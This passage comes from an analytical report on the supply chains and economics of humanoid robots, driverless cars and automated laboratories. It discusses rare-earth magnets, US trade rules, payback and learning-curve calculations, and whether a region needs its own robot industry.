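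At $100 per kilogram, a robot's magnets cost $200, but without them a company can't finish a robot with $50,000 of other parts. A company that builds 100 robots a week could buy a year's supply of magnets for about $1 million. That would protect it from a delay of a few months, if it could get a license to buy that much.

Engineers can also reduce the need for rare earths. Magnet makers can put dysprosium only at the edges of the magnet's grains, where it helps most, instead of throughout. Some motors use cheap ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths. For a given current in the windings, a motor's torque is roughly proportional to the strength of its magnets times the volume of its rotor. A ferrite magnet has a field of about 0.4 tesla and a neodymium magnet about 1.3, so a ferrite motor needs about three times the rotor volume to produce the same torque. The larger rotor may be acceptable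 in a car or a wheeled warehouse robot, but it will not fit in a robot's finger.

New suppliers are appearing too. MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets in Texas, and Lynas, an Australian company, began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025. But Global Rift cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that all projects planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of world demand for these magnets by 2035. The EU aims to get no more than 65% of its rare earths from any single outside country by 2030, but The Next Web reports that the EU has almost no refineries of its own.

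### Dependence in both directions

China's robot makers also rely on foreign suppliers. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, found that Schaeffler and the Japanese companies THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A Chinese ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for key components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. US companies get an A for computing.

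Most large Chinese humanoid makers use Nvidia's products, and five of them were among the first to receive its latest robot computer. US export controls have so far focused on chips for data centers, but MERICS warns that they could extend to robot chips as those become more powerful. Chinese companies could switch to other chips, but they would have to adapt software they built and tested with Nvidia's tools.

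It is hard to tell whether China relies more on foreign robot parts or other countries rely more on Chinese ones. MERICS reports that China has 63% of the key companies that supply humanoid parts, but counting companies gives a small bracket maker the same weight as Harmonic Drive Systems. VerWey cites headlines that foreign companies supply 75% of China's robot components, but thinks that figure is probably too high because many Chinese suppliers aren't publicly traded and sell only at home. According to Digital Today, China aims to have a resilient domestic supply chain by 2027 that relies less on Japan and Germany.

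American companies depend on China even when they design their own parts. Digital Today cites a Wall Street Journal report that Tesla develops many of Optimus's parts itself but relies on Chinese companies to make custom parts at a reasonable price.

The United States has responded by restricting finished robots. On July 28, 2026, its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, unless the Pentagon grants an exemption. Without approval, companies generally can't import or sell a device that contains a radio. The rule affects German and South Korean makers as well as Chinese ones. Companies can still sell models that already have approval, and owners can keep using them. The Chinese maker Unitree warned investors of risks to US sales of its future models but said its main current ones remain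 approved (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

The FCC's list of restricted equipment covers foreign drones and their critical components, but its entry for robots covers only the robots themselves. How the new rule applies to a robot assembled in Texas from Chinese joints depends on the definition of "foreign-produced". If such a robot counts as American, the rule could move assembly to the United States without reducing the dependence on Chinese parts.

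### The price of avoiding Chinese parts

In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an earlier version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. It used estimated part prices, not Tesla's accounts. The second figure is higher partly because other countries make few of these parts today. A factory in Germany or Mexico would probably charge less per joint if it received orders for a million.

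Finished robots show a similar price gap, but it is harder to interpret. MERICS lists Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, Optimus at €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more as comparable models, although the G1 is about the height of a child and Atlas is a full-size machine for factory work. Chinese makers are also in a price war, so some of their prices may not cover their costs. Still, both comparisons suggest that avoiding Chinese parts today costs a company considerably more.

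### Sensors and bodies for driverless cars

Driverless taxis depend less on scarce parts than humanoids do, because the car industry already makes most of what they need. Chinese companies, led by Hesai and RoboSense, make most of the lidar in passenger cars. A fleet of 4,500 taxis with four lidars each would need 18,000 units, while Hesai alone shipped more than a million in 2025. Waymo designs its own lidar, which protects it from a ban on Chinese units but means it can't simply buy a replacement if its own production fails.

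The vehicle itself can be a bigger supply problem. Waymo's newest taxi is an electric van built in China by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo then installs its own computers, sensors and communications equipment in Arizona.

This division of work fits the connected-vehicle rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule bans new passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware, such as cellular modems, starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control can't avoid the rule by building connected cars in the United States. But the rule doesn't ban Chinese lidar or cameras, or a vehicle body that arrives without the restricted equipment.

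If a later rule or tariff blocked the Chinese van, Waymo could use another vehicle, and it has an agreement with Hyundai. But switching would take much longer than ordering new vehicles, because Waymo would have to move the sensors, adjust the software to different brakes and steering, and gather new evidence of safety.

TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Hesai. The list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases, but it may discourage private customers too.

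### Supplies for automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory needs few robots but a constant supply of reagents, plates and pipette tips. In the GPT-5 protein project, Ginkgo's laboratory filled 480 plates with 384 wells each, or 184,320 wells in all. Adding three liquids to that many wells, with a fresh tip each time, would take more than half a million tips.

Laboratories ran short of pipette tips during the COVID-19 pandemic, when testing centers bought them in huge numbers. A person can sometimes manage with a different brand, but a pipetting robot needs tips that fit its nozzles and match the length set in its software. In Google's VERID tests, raising the tips by 1.5 millimeters helped turn a badly wrong dilution into a nearly correct one. A substitute tip of a slightly different length could make an accurate dilution wrong, so the laboratory has to test it first.

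Export controls on rare earths are less of a threat to automated laboratories. A pipetting robot contains only a few motors and can last for years. A laboratory that studies compounds of yttrium, one of the seven metals under license, may need only grams at a time, so it can store a long supply. Shortages of specialized instruments and their spare parts are a greater risk, because a laboratory often has only one of each. If a part for its light-measuring instrument takes three months to arrive, the laboratory can't measure the samples its robots mix during that time.

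### Parts or models as the limit

Nate Evans, who runs an AI business for the Japanese parts supplier MISUMI, argues that factory capacity will limit the number of robots more than AI will. Evans says few qualified companies make actuators and new capacity takes years to build, The Next Web reports. Evans has a commercial interest in this view, but the market shares and lead times of gears and roller screws support it. A developer can copy a better model to every robot in a fleet within days, while a gear factory has to order machines, train staff and wait for customers to test its products to expand.

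Other evidence suggests that parts aren't the main limit yet. According to MERICS, China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world's total, and they went mainly to training centers, research laboratories, logistics companies and factories. Suppliers were able to provide the parts for these robots, but the founder of UBTech says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* also describes the hardware as maturing while gaps in software remain.

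Robot models are also short of training data. They need recordings of images, movement and touch, which are far scarcer than the text that language models learn from. MERICS adds that companies can't easily share such recordings because their robots differ. VerWey describes data for training in simulation as expensive to collect and, in some cases, nonexistent.

The two limits affect each other through the price that a buyer can afford. The Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid pays for itself at CNY 160,000, because it would replace a worker who costs CNY 80,000 a year for two years. If the robot does a fraction $q$ of a worker's job, the highest affordable price is

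$$P = 2 \times 80{,}000 \times q.$$

At half a worker's output, this is CNY 80,000. The average Chinese humanoid costs CNY 300,000 to 500,000, about four to six times as much. A model that doubled the robot's output would help the buyer as much as a supplier that halved its price, but neither change alone would close the gap. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and the staff who help when the robot fails. A robot that worked two shifts could justify a higher price.

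Better software can also reduce the need for scarce parts, as when Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key using cameras alone. A wheeled base doesn't need the roller screws and gears that legs do. But robots may be unable to do some tasks until touch sensors improve, because a model can't learn from contact that the robot doesn't measure.

For now, robots' limited abilities probably hold back sales more than the supply of parts does, except where a government blocks a shipment. If an AI model made humanoids clearly worth buying, parts could quickly become the limit. A company that wanted a million robots the following year would depend on makers of roller screws and strain-wave gears whose factories were built for a much smaller market.

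Software-only AI also depends on scarce hardware, and a shortage of advanced chips can slow training or limit the number of users. But many people can share one server, and most already own the phone or computer they use to reach it. A chatbot company that gains a million users may need more servers, while supplying a humanoid to each of a million households requires building a million robots.

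## How fast fleets can grow, and why the region matters

When Waymo corrected its software in June 2026, every driverless car in its fleet had the new version within two weeks. Adding cars takes much longer. The company's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and its November recall 4,488, which suggests that the fleet grew by about four cars a day. Someone had to build and pay for each car, fit its sensors, find it a place to park and charge, and repair it when it broke down.

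Machines also wear out. If factories build $P$ robots a year and each robot lasts $L$ years, the fleet levels off at $P \times L$. A factory that builds 100,000 humanoids a year, each lasting five years, can support a fleet of 500,000. After that, every new robot replaces an old one. Factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

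### Counting robots

The number of humanoids is growing very fast, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Two market research firms, Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, estimated worldwide shipments, while a Chinese industry alliance counted only Chinese makers and still got a higher number. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that a third research firm, IDC, found that China shipped more than 19,000 humanoids, 77.9% of the world total.

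| Count for January to June 2026 | Humanoids shipped | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | About 24,400, calculated from China's share | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |

China's share is just as uncertain. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) covers the same six months as the 77.9% figure. One figure may be based on where the robots were sold and the other on who made them. Counts also differ in whether they include robots with arms and wheels. In every count, China leads by a wide margin and shipments have multiplied since 2025.

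Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up 210% on 2025, according to 第一财经's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). That implies about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint's 2026 forecast is well below the projection of 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite.

Over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and collecting training data, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Another 19% guide visitors or serve in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. If shipments kept tripling every year, humanoids would overtake industrial robots in 2029. Stage shows and university laboratories can't absorb a million robots, so growth on that scale would have to come from factories, warehouses and homes, where the robots have to pay for themselves.

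Annual installations of industrial robots are growing more slowly, from a much larger base. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. These forecasts are based on past trends continuing, so they would not capture a sudden improvement in what robots can do.

Even here the statistics conflict. MERICS gives China's 2025 output of industrial robots as 556,000 in one place and 773,074 in another. The source for the smaller number dates from August 2025, so it can't cover the whole year. The larger number exceeds the IFR's total for installations worldwide, so Chinese officials must count machines that the IFR leaves out.

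### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

A buyer wants to know how soon the savings will cover the price. The payback time is

$$T = \frac{C}{nqw - m},$$

where $C$ is the robot's price, $w$ is the yearly cost of one worker, $q$ is the share of a worker's output that the robot achieves in a shift, $n$ is the number of shifts and $m$ is the yearly running cost. The table uses the labor cost of CNY 80,000 a year from the Guotai Securities calculation that MERICS reports. The first row is Guotai's price limit, and the other rows use the current price range of Chinese humanoids.

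| Price (CNY) | Output compared with a worker | Shifts a day | Payback without running costs | Payback if running costs are 10% of the price each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 100% | 1 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 300,000 | 100% | 1 | 3.75 years | 6 years |
| 300,000 | 50% | 1 | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| 300,000 | 50% | 2 | 3.75 years | 6 years |
| 300,000 | 50% | 3 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
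| 500,000 | 50% | 2 | 6.25 years | 16.7 years |

The last column shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. A robot that works one shift at half human speed saves CNY 40,000 a year. If CNY 30,000 of that is spent on repairs, electricity and help from staff, only CNY 10,000 a year is left to cover the robot's price.

Extra shifts are the easiest way to shorten the payback time, and hardware makers are working to make them possible. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own batteries, so it doesn't have to stop for hours to charge. But a night shift saves money only if the factory has work to do at night, and it wears the robot out sooner. A robot that lasts 20,000 working hours would wear out in 3.3 years if it worked three shifts of 2,000 hours a year each, which is about how long it would take to pay for itself.

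Wages matter as much as price. A German employer who pays a worker €50,000 a year might buy the cheaper Chinese humanoid for about €36,000. At half human speed, and before running costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than a year and a half, compared with 7.5 years in the Chinese example. The employer would also have to pay for installation and a risk assessment, which could cost more than the robot. Even so, the countries with the strongest reason to buy robots may not be the ones that can make them cheaply.

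### Learning curves

Products often get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers simplify the design, and larger orders justify better machines. In many industries, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubles:

$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost when $x_0$ units have been built, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by the fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$, which economists call the learning rate.

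Companies shipped about 40,000 humanoids from 2024 to the middle of 2026, based on Counterpoint's figures for the last 18 months. If the price was then CNY 300,000, the formula gives the number they would have to build before the price reached Guotai's limit. The last column uses the lower limit for a robot that does half a worker's job.

| Learning rate | Total built before the price reaches CNY 160,000 | Total built before it reaches CNY 80,000 |
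|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280,000 | 2.4 million |
| 15% | 580,000 | 11 million |
| 10% | 2.5 million | 240 million |

At 50,000 robots a year, companies would reach a total of 280,000 in about five years and 2.5 million in about 49. If production doubled every year, they would reach those totals in 2028 and 2031. The table also shows that better software would help, because a robot that matches a worker's speed becomes worth buying after a fraction of the production that a half-speed robot needs.

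Nobody has yet measured a reliable learning rate for humanoids. The designs are still changing, many of the robots shipped so far are small and cheap, and a price war can lower prices even if costs don't fall. Some parts also have little room to get cheaper. If CNY 90,000 of the price is for batteries, cameras and other parts that the car and phone industries already make by the million, the rest has to fall by two thirds. At a learning rate of 20%, that takes about 1.2 million robots instead of 280,000. Growth in production is also partly a result of falling prices as well as a cause of them, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

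### Robots that build robots

Growth could be much faster if robots supplied the labor to make more robots. Suppose that making one humanoid takes 2,000 hours of human work, including the work in mines, foundries and gear factories. Suppose also that a robot works 6,000 hours a year at half human speed. It then does the equivalent of 3,000 hours, enough for one and a half new robots. If every robot does this work and labor is the only limit, the number of robots $N$ grows as

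$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Hq}{h}N,$$

where $H$ is the robot's working hours per year, $q$ its speed compared with a person and $h$ the hours of human work in each robot. With these numbers, the fleet doubles every five and a half months, and 1,000 robots become 1.8 million in five years. No human workforce can grow like that, because people take two decades to raise and train.

Some of this already happens on a small scale. A press photograph on IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) shows Yaskawa's robots assembling other robots. Bai and colleagues tested agents that could add equipment to a laboratory, which hints that AI could also take over some of the engineering.

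The main weakness of the argument is the assumption that robots can do all the work. If they can do 80% of it and the number of people stays the same, output can rise at most fivefold, because people must still do the remaining 20%. At 90%, the limit is tenfold. Automating only the final assembly line would make the people who grind gears or repair furnaces the bottleneck.

Robots also need machines to work with. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, compares the supply chain to a Russian doll, with robots on the outside, then parts, then materials and the machine tools that shape them. The United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. It makes ordinary machine tools, but Sun found no confirmed American maker that produces small-gear grinders or precision grinders in volume. Robots can't cut a strain-wave gear without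 such a grinder, however many robots there are. If a new grinder takes a year to arrive, a gear factory can't double its output every five months.

Supporters of the idea can reply that robots would eventually make the grinders too, and that AI is improving quickly enough to shorten the delays. This is possible, so today's growth rates are a poor guide to the 2030s. But installation figures show no such acceleration yet. A fall in the human hours needed to make a robot and all its parts would be an early sign, and a much better one than the number of robots on a robot maker's own assembly line.

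### The case for regional capacity

Each of these limits on growth affects some places more than others. An argument common in industrial policy holds that a region's own suppliers, installers and regulators decide how many machines it can deploy. It rests on four premises:

1. Robot makers with parts suppliers nearby can redesign their machines faster.
2. Systems integrators and repair technicians have to be close to the machines.
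3. Robots learn from data collected in real workplaces.
4. Local test sites and regulators decide where machines may run.

If all four are true, a region with many robots collects more data, trains more technicians and gives its suppliers larger orders, so its next robots are better and cheaper. Other regions then fall further behind, even if their companies can download the same AI model.

### Suppliers and redesign

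China provides the best evidence that nearby suppliers are useful. MERICS maps China's robot companies into three clusters, around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. Shenzhen alone has seven leading humanoid companies, along with the industrial robot maker Inovance. Many of the robots' parts come from the electric-vehicle industry in the same areas. The carmakers GAC and XPeng also make robots. GAC's GoMate uses batteries derived from its electric cars, and XPeng's Iron uses the company's driving software to help it navigate.

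Local governments have tried to divide up the work. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on core hardware such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles. Each government has chosen something that a local company already does well.

Suppose a robot's wrist needs ten redesigns before it stops breaking. The ten rounds take more than a year if each new part takes six weeks to make and ship from another continent, but only ten weeks if a workshop across town delivers each part in a week. Shipping distance explains only part of this difference, since a courier can fly a small part around the world in a few days. A nearby supplier can also visit and see the broken wrist, which may help them spot the cause sooner, and they may give a neighbor's small order priority.

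This doesn't prove that the clusters caused China's lead. Subsidies, low prices and a huge manufacturing sector could explain much of it. Good suppliers help companies build robots, but they don't create demand for those robots. Japan makes some of the best robot parts in the world, and the Chinese ranking that MERICS cites puts it ahead of China in key components. Yet the five largest humanoid makers in Counterpoint's count are all Chinese, and the IFR reports that industrial robot installations in Japan fell by 19% in 2025.

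### Installers, data and permission to operate

Robots need local installers because a systems integrator has to measure the site, fit the gripper, set the speed limits and assess the risks. If a team of three takes three weeks for each robot, it can install about 16 a year, so installing 10,000 robots in a year would take more than 600 teams. Repairs have to be local too. If 1,000 robots each work 16 hours a day and need a technician once every 500 hours, the fleet needs 32 repairs a day, and customers whose production lines have stopped won't wait for a technician to fly in.

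Demand for integrators may shrink, though. The IFR says easier programming and system integration are already making installation cheaper. A model that can learn a new job from a spoken instruction would remove some of the programming, but not physical work such as bolting the robot to the floor or replacing a worn gear.

Training data are less tied to one place. China has built large training centers in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei, where start-ups share data from robots practicing tasks, according to MERICS. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, runs its own facilities for the same purpose. 杨 reports that shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, have become important places to collect data. A company with customers nearby can collect such data more easily.

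But companies can use data from other countries. Figure's robots improved greatly after training on videos from 108 countries, and Google DeepMind tested an American robot in car plants in Hungary and Germany. Galbot, one of AgiBot's Chinese rivals, prefers simulated data. Robots do need experience of real work, but a company can get it abroad if a factory there will let it in and its robots are similar enough to use the data.

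Of the limits on fleet growth, permission to operate is the most local. When California took Waymo's cars off its freeways, a better supply chain could not have put them back. A British company with perfect cars would still have to wait until the country's self-driving law is fully in force. Governments can also speed up deployment without making any parts themselves. MERICS reports that China's industry ministry and the governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have opened centers where companies can test robots for industry.

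The regional argument is weakest for automated laboratories. A researcher in one country can order an experiment over the internet from a laboratory in another, as Ginkgo's customers do, and receive the results as a file. Governments have still funded several of these laboratories. A-Lab belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, and Canada gave the University of Toronto C$200 million in 2023 for a consortium that develops self-driving laboratories. In November 2025, an executive order on the Genesis Mission, a US program for AI in science, required the Department of Energy to review its robotic laboratories. A public laboratory trains local staff and can give local researchers priority, but a country can also buy access from abroad, unless the samples are dangerous, secret or too fragile to ship.

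### Trade, overcapacity and shared models

Companies can import parts, which is one objection to the regional argument. China buys most of its special ball screws from German and Japanese companies and still makes most of the world's humanoids. But governments can disrupt this trade, as Chinese export licenses for magnets have shown. A region that relies on trade therefore needs several suppliers or a stockpile more than it needs a factory for every part.

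The push for regional industries has also produced more companies than the market can support. MERICS found that Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of some automation projects or give discounts to buyers of humanoids. A national fund and three regional ones are to invest CNY 1 trillion over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Beijing has a separate fund of CNY 100 billion for AI and robotics.

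About 150 Chinese companies now make humanoids. The five largest shipped about 86% of the world's total in the first half of 2026, and all other companies shipped about 3,000 robots. Even if Chinese companies had made all of those, the other 145 would have averaged about 20 each, too few to pay for a factory or move far along a learning curve. An official of China's economic planning agency has publicly warned that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and less money for research.

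Shipment figures also include humanoids that publicly funded training centers buy to collect data. These sales don't show that any employer finds the robots worth their price, and some of the demand would disappear if the subsidies ended.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer see a parallel with electric cars. Chinese provinces wasted enormous sums on competing carmakers, but the survivors now lead the world. The same could happen with robots. However, electric cars had a ready market because people already bought millions of cars a year, while it is not yet clear that humanoids can do useful work. Many local governments also have large debts and may not be able to fund competing robot makers in the same way.

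Another objection is that if one AI model can control many kinds of robot, a country could buy bodies from China and software from the United States without having either industry itself. Google DeepMind's model already runs Apptronik's robot, and Berman and colleagues tested general language models on robots with very different bodies. This weakens the link between making robots and having good ones, but a country would still need installers and technicians. The models also aren't fully general yet. Galbot, for example, uses three separate models for gripping, navigation and shop work.

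### Making robots and using them

Separating the capacity to make robots from the capacity to use them resolves much of the disagreement. Installation figures from the IFR (for 2024, from The Robot Report and IFR) show how much the two can differ.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Position as a maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | Domestic brands supply 55% of its new robots |
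| United States | About 34,000 | About 38,500 | Imports most types |
| Japan | About 44,500 | 36,219 | Leader in robots and precision parts |
| South Korea | About 30,600 | 30,000 | Owns Boston Dynamics through Hyundai |
| Germany | 26,982 | Under 25,000 | Strong in parts; Chinese owner for the robot maker Kuka |
| India | About 9,100 | Almost 10,500 | Small domestic industry |

The United States overtook Japan in 2025 to become the second-largest market, although it imports most of its robots. In Brazil, installations rose by 38%, probably because Chinese carmakers were building plants there. Both examples suggest that robots are installed where the factories are, even if they are made elsewhere. Even in China, installations by foreign suppliers grew faster in 2025 (27%) than those by domestic suppliers (15%), according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*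 (2026).

Totals favor large countries, so the IFR also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In IFR figures from November 2026, South Korea ranks first with 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers. Singapore has 873 and Germany 469, while the world average is 152. Singapore is the clearest example of a small country using robots intensively without a large robot industry of its own.

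These figures are limited evidence about embodied AI because they mostly count arms that repeat a fixed program, which need less support after installation than a robot with a learned model. A few large electronics or car plants can also raise a small country's robot density without making robots common in its other workplaces. Singapore has some regional capacity in its engineers, technical schools and regulators, but it lacks robot manufacturing.

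The case for regional capacity is therefore stronger for using robots than for making them. Every region that wants many robots needs people who can install, repair and inspect them, and rules that let them run, but it doesn't need to make its own gears. A government might still want domestic production for security reasons, such as supplying its army or protecting against an embargo, but local parts can slow deployment by making each robot more expensive.

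### What governments have tried

China has the longest record, having begun its national robotics strategy about ten years ago. Domestic brands' share of its new industrial robots rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*. The share slipped to 55% in 2025. The IFR's president credits the strategy with modernizing Chinese industry. It probably helped, but rising wages, a shrinking workforce and the boom in electric cars would have increased demand for robots anyway, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

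A newer Chinese roadmap sets a goal of doubling the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2030. The IFR expects humanoids to reach the commercial market only toward the end of the five-year plan that runs to 2030, and does not expect general-purpose humanoids to become common in factories or homes in the near or medium term. It thinks AI will spread first through ordinary industrial robots, over the next five to ten years. This seems plausible given what humanoids cost and how slowly they work, although the IFR represents the industry that sells ordinary robots.

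Europe has the skills to install robots, but they are of little use when factories aren't investing. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot installations in the EU fell by 11% in 2025, and that installations in Germany, which accounts for 41% of the EU total, fell by 8%. Carmakers are the largest buyers in Germany, but their share shrank. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, yet its market has been flat since 2019, at about 31,000 robots a year. The IFR expects new car plants to increase installations there in 2027 and 2028.

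The United States has relied on trade restrictions. In July 2026, its communications regulator stopped approving new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots after security agencies warned of cyberattacks and supply risks (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that even a new variant of an approved model needs a new authorization. A foreign company can therefore keep selling an approved robot but may not be able to sell an improved version. Because hardware changes every few months, this is a serious handicap for the company, and its American customers miss out on the improvements.

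In September 2025 the Commerce Department began a broader investigation into imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts under Section 232, a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports for reasons of national security. President Trump announced the outcome on October 28, 2026, in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026). It found that the imports threaten national security because American companies don't make enough of these machines, which the country needs to build aircraft, ships and weapons. But it set no tariffs, according to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026).

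Instead, the commerce secretary and the trade representative have to negotiate with trading partners and update the president within 180 days, by April 26, 2027. If the talks fail, the president can impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or start a program to encourage investment in American production. The proclamation names no country.

A Boston Dynamics vice president said the US review of imported robots shows that the government will support a domestic supply chain, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics had already announced investments to expand production in the United States. Bob Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts maker Novanta, worries more about the shortage of American sensors, actuators and precision gears.

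Tariffs could worsen or ease that shortage, depending on what they cover. Suppose an American company assembles a robot from $50,000 of parts, of which $30,000 are imported. A 25% tariff on parts would add $7,500 to its costs. A tariff on finished robots alone would protect it from foreign competitors but encourage it to keep importing the parts. For a factory that buys a foreign arm for $40,000 and saves $30,000 a year, a 25% tariff on finished robots would lengthen the payback time from 16 months to 20. A large company could absorb that, but a small workshop already unsure about its first robot might wait.
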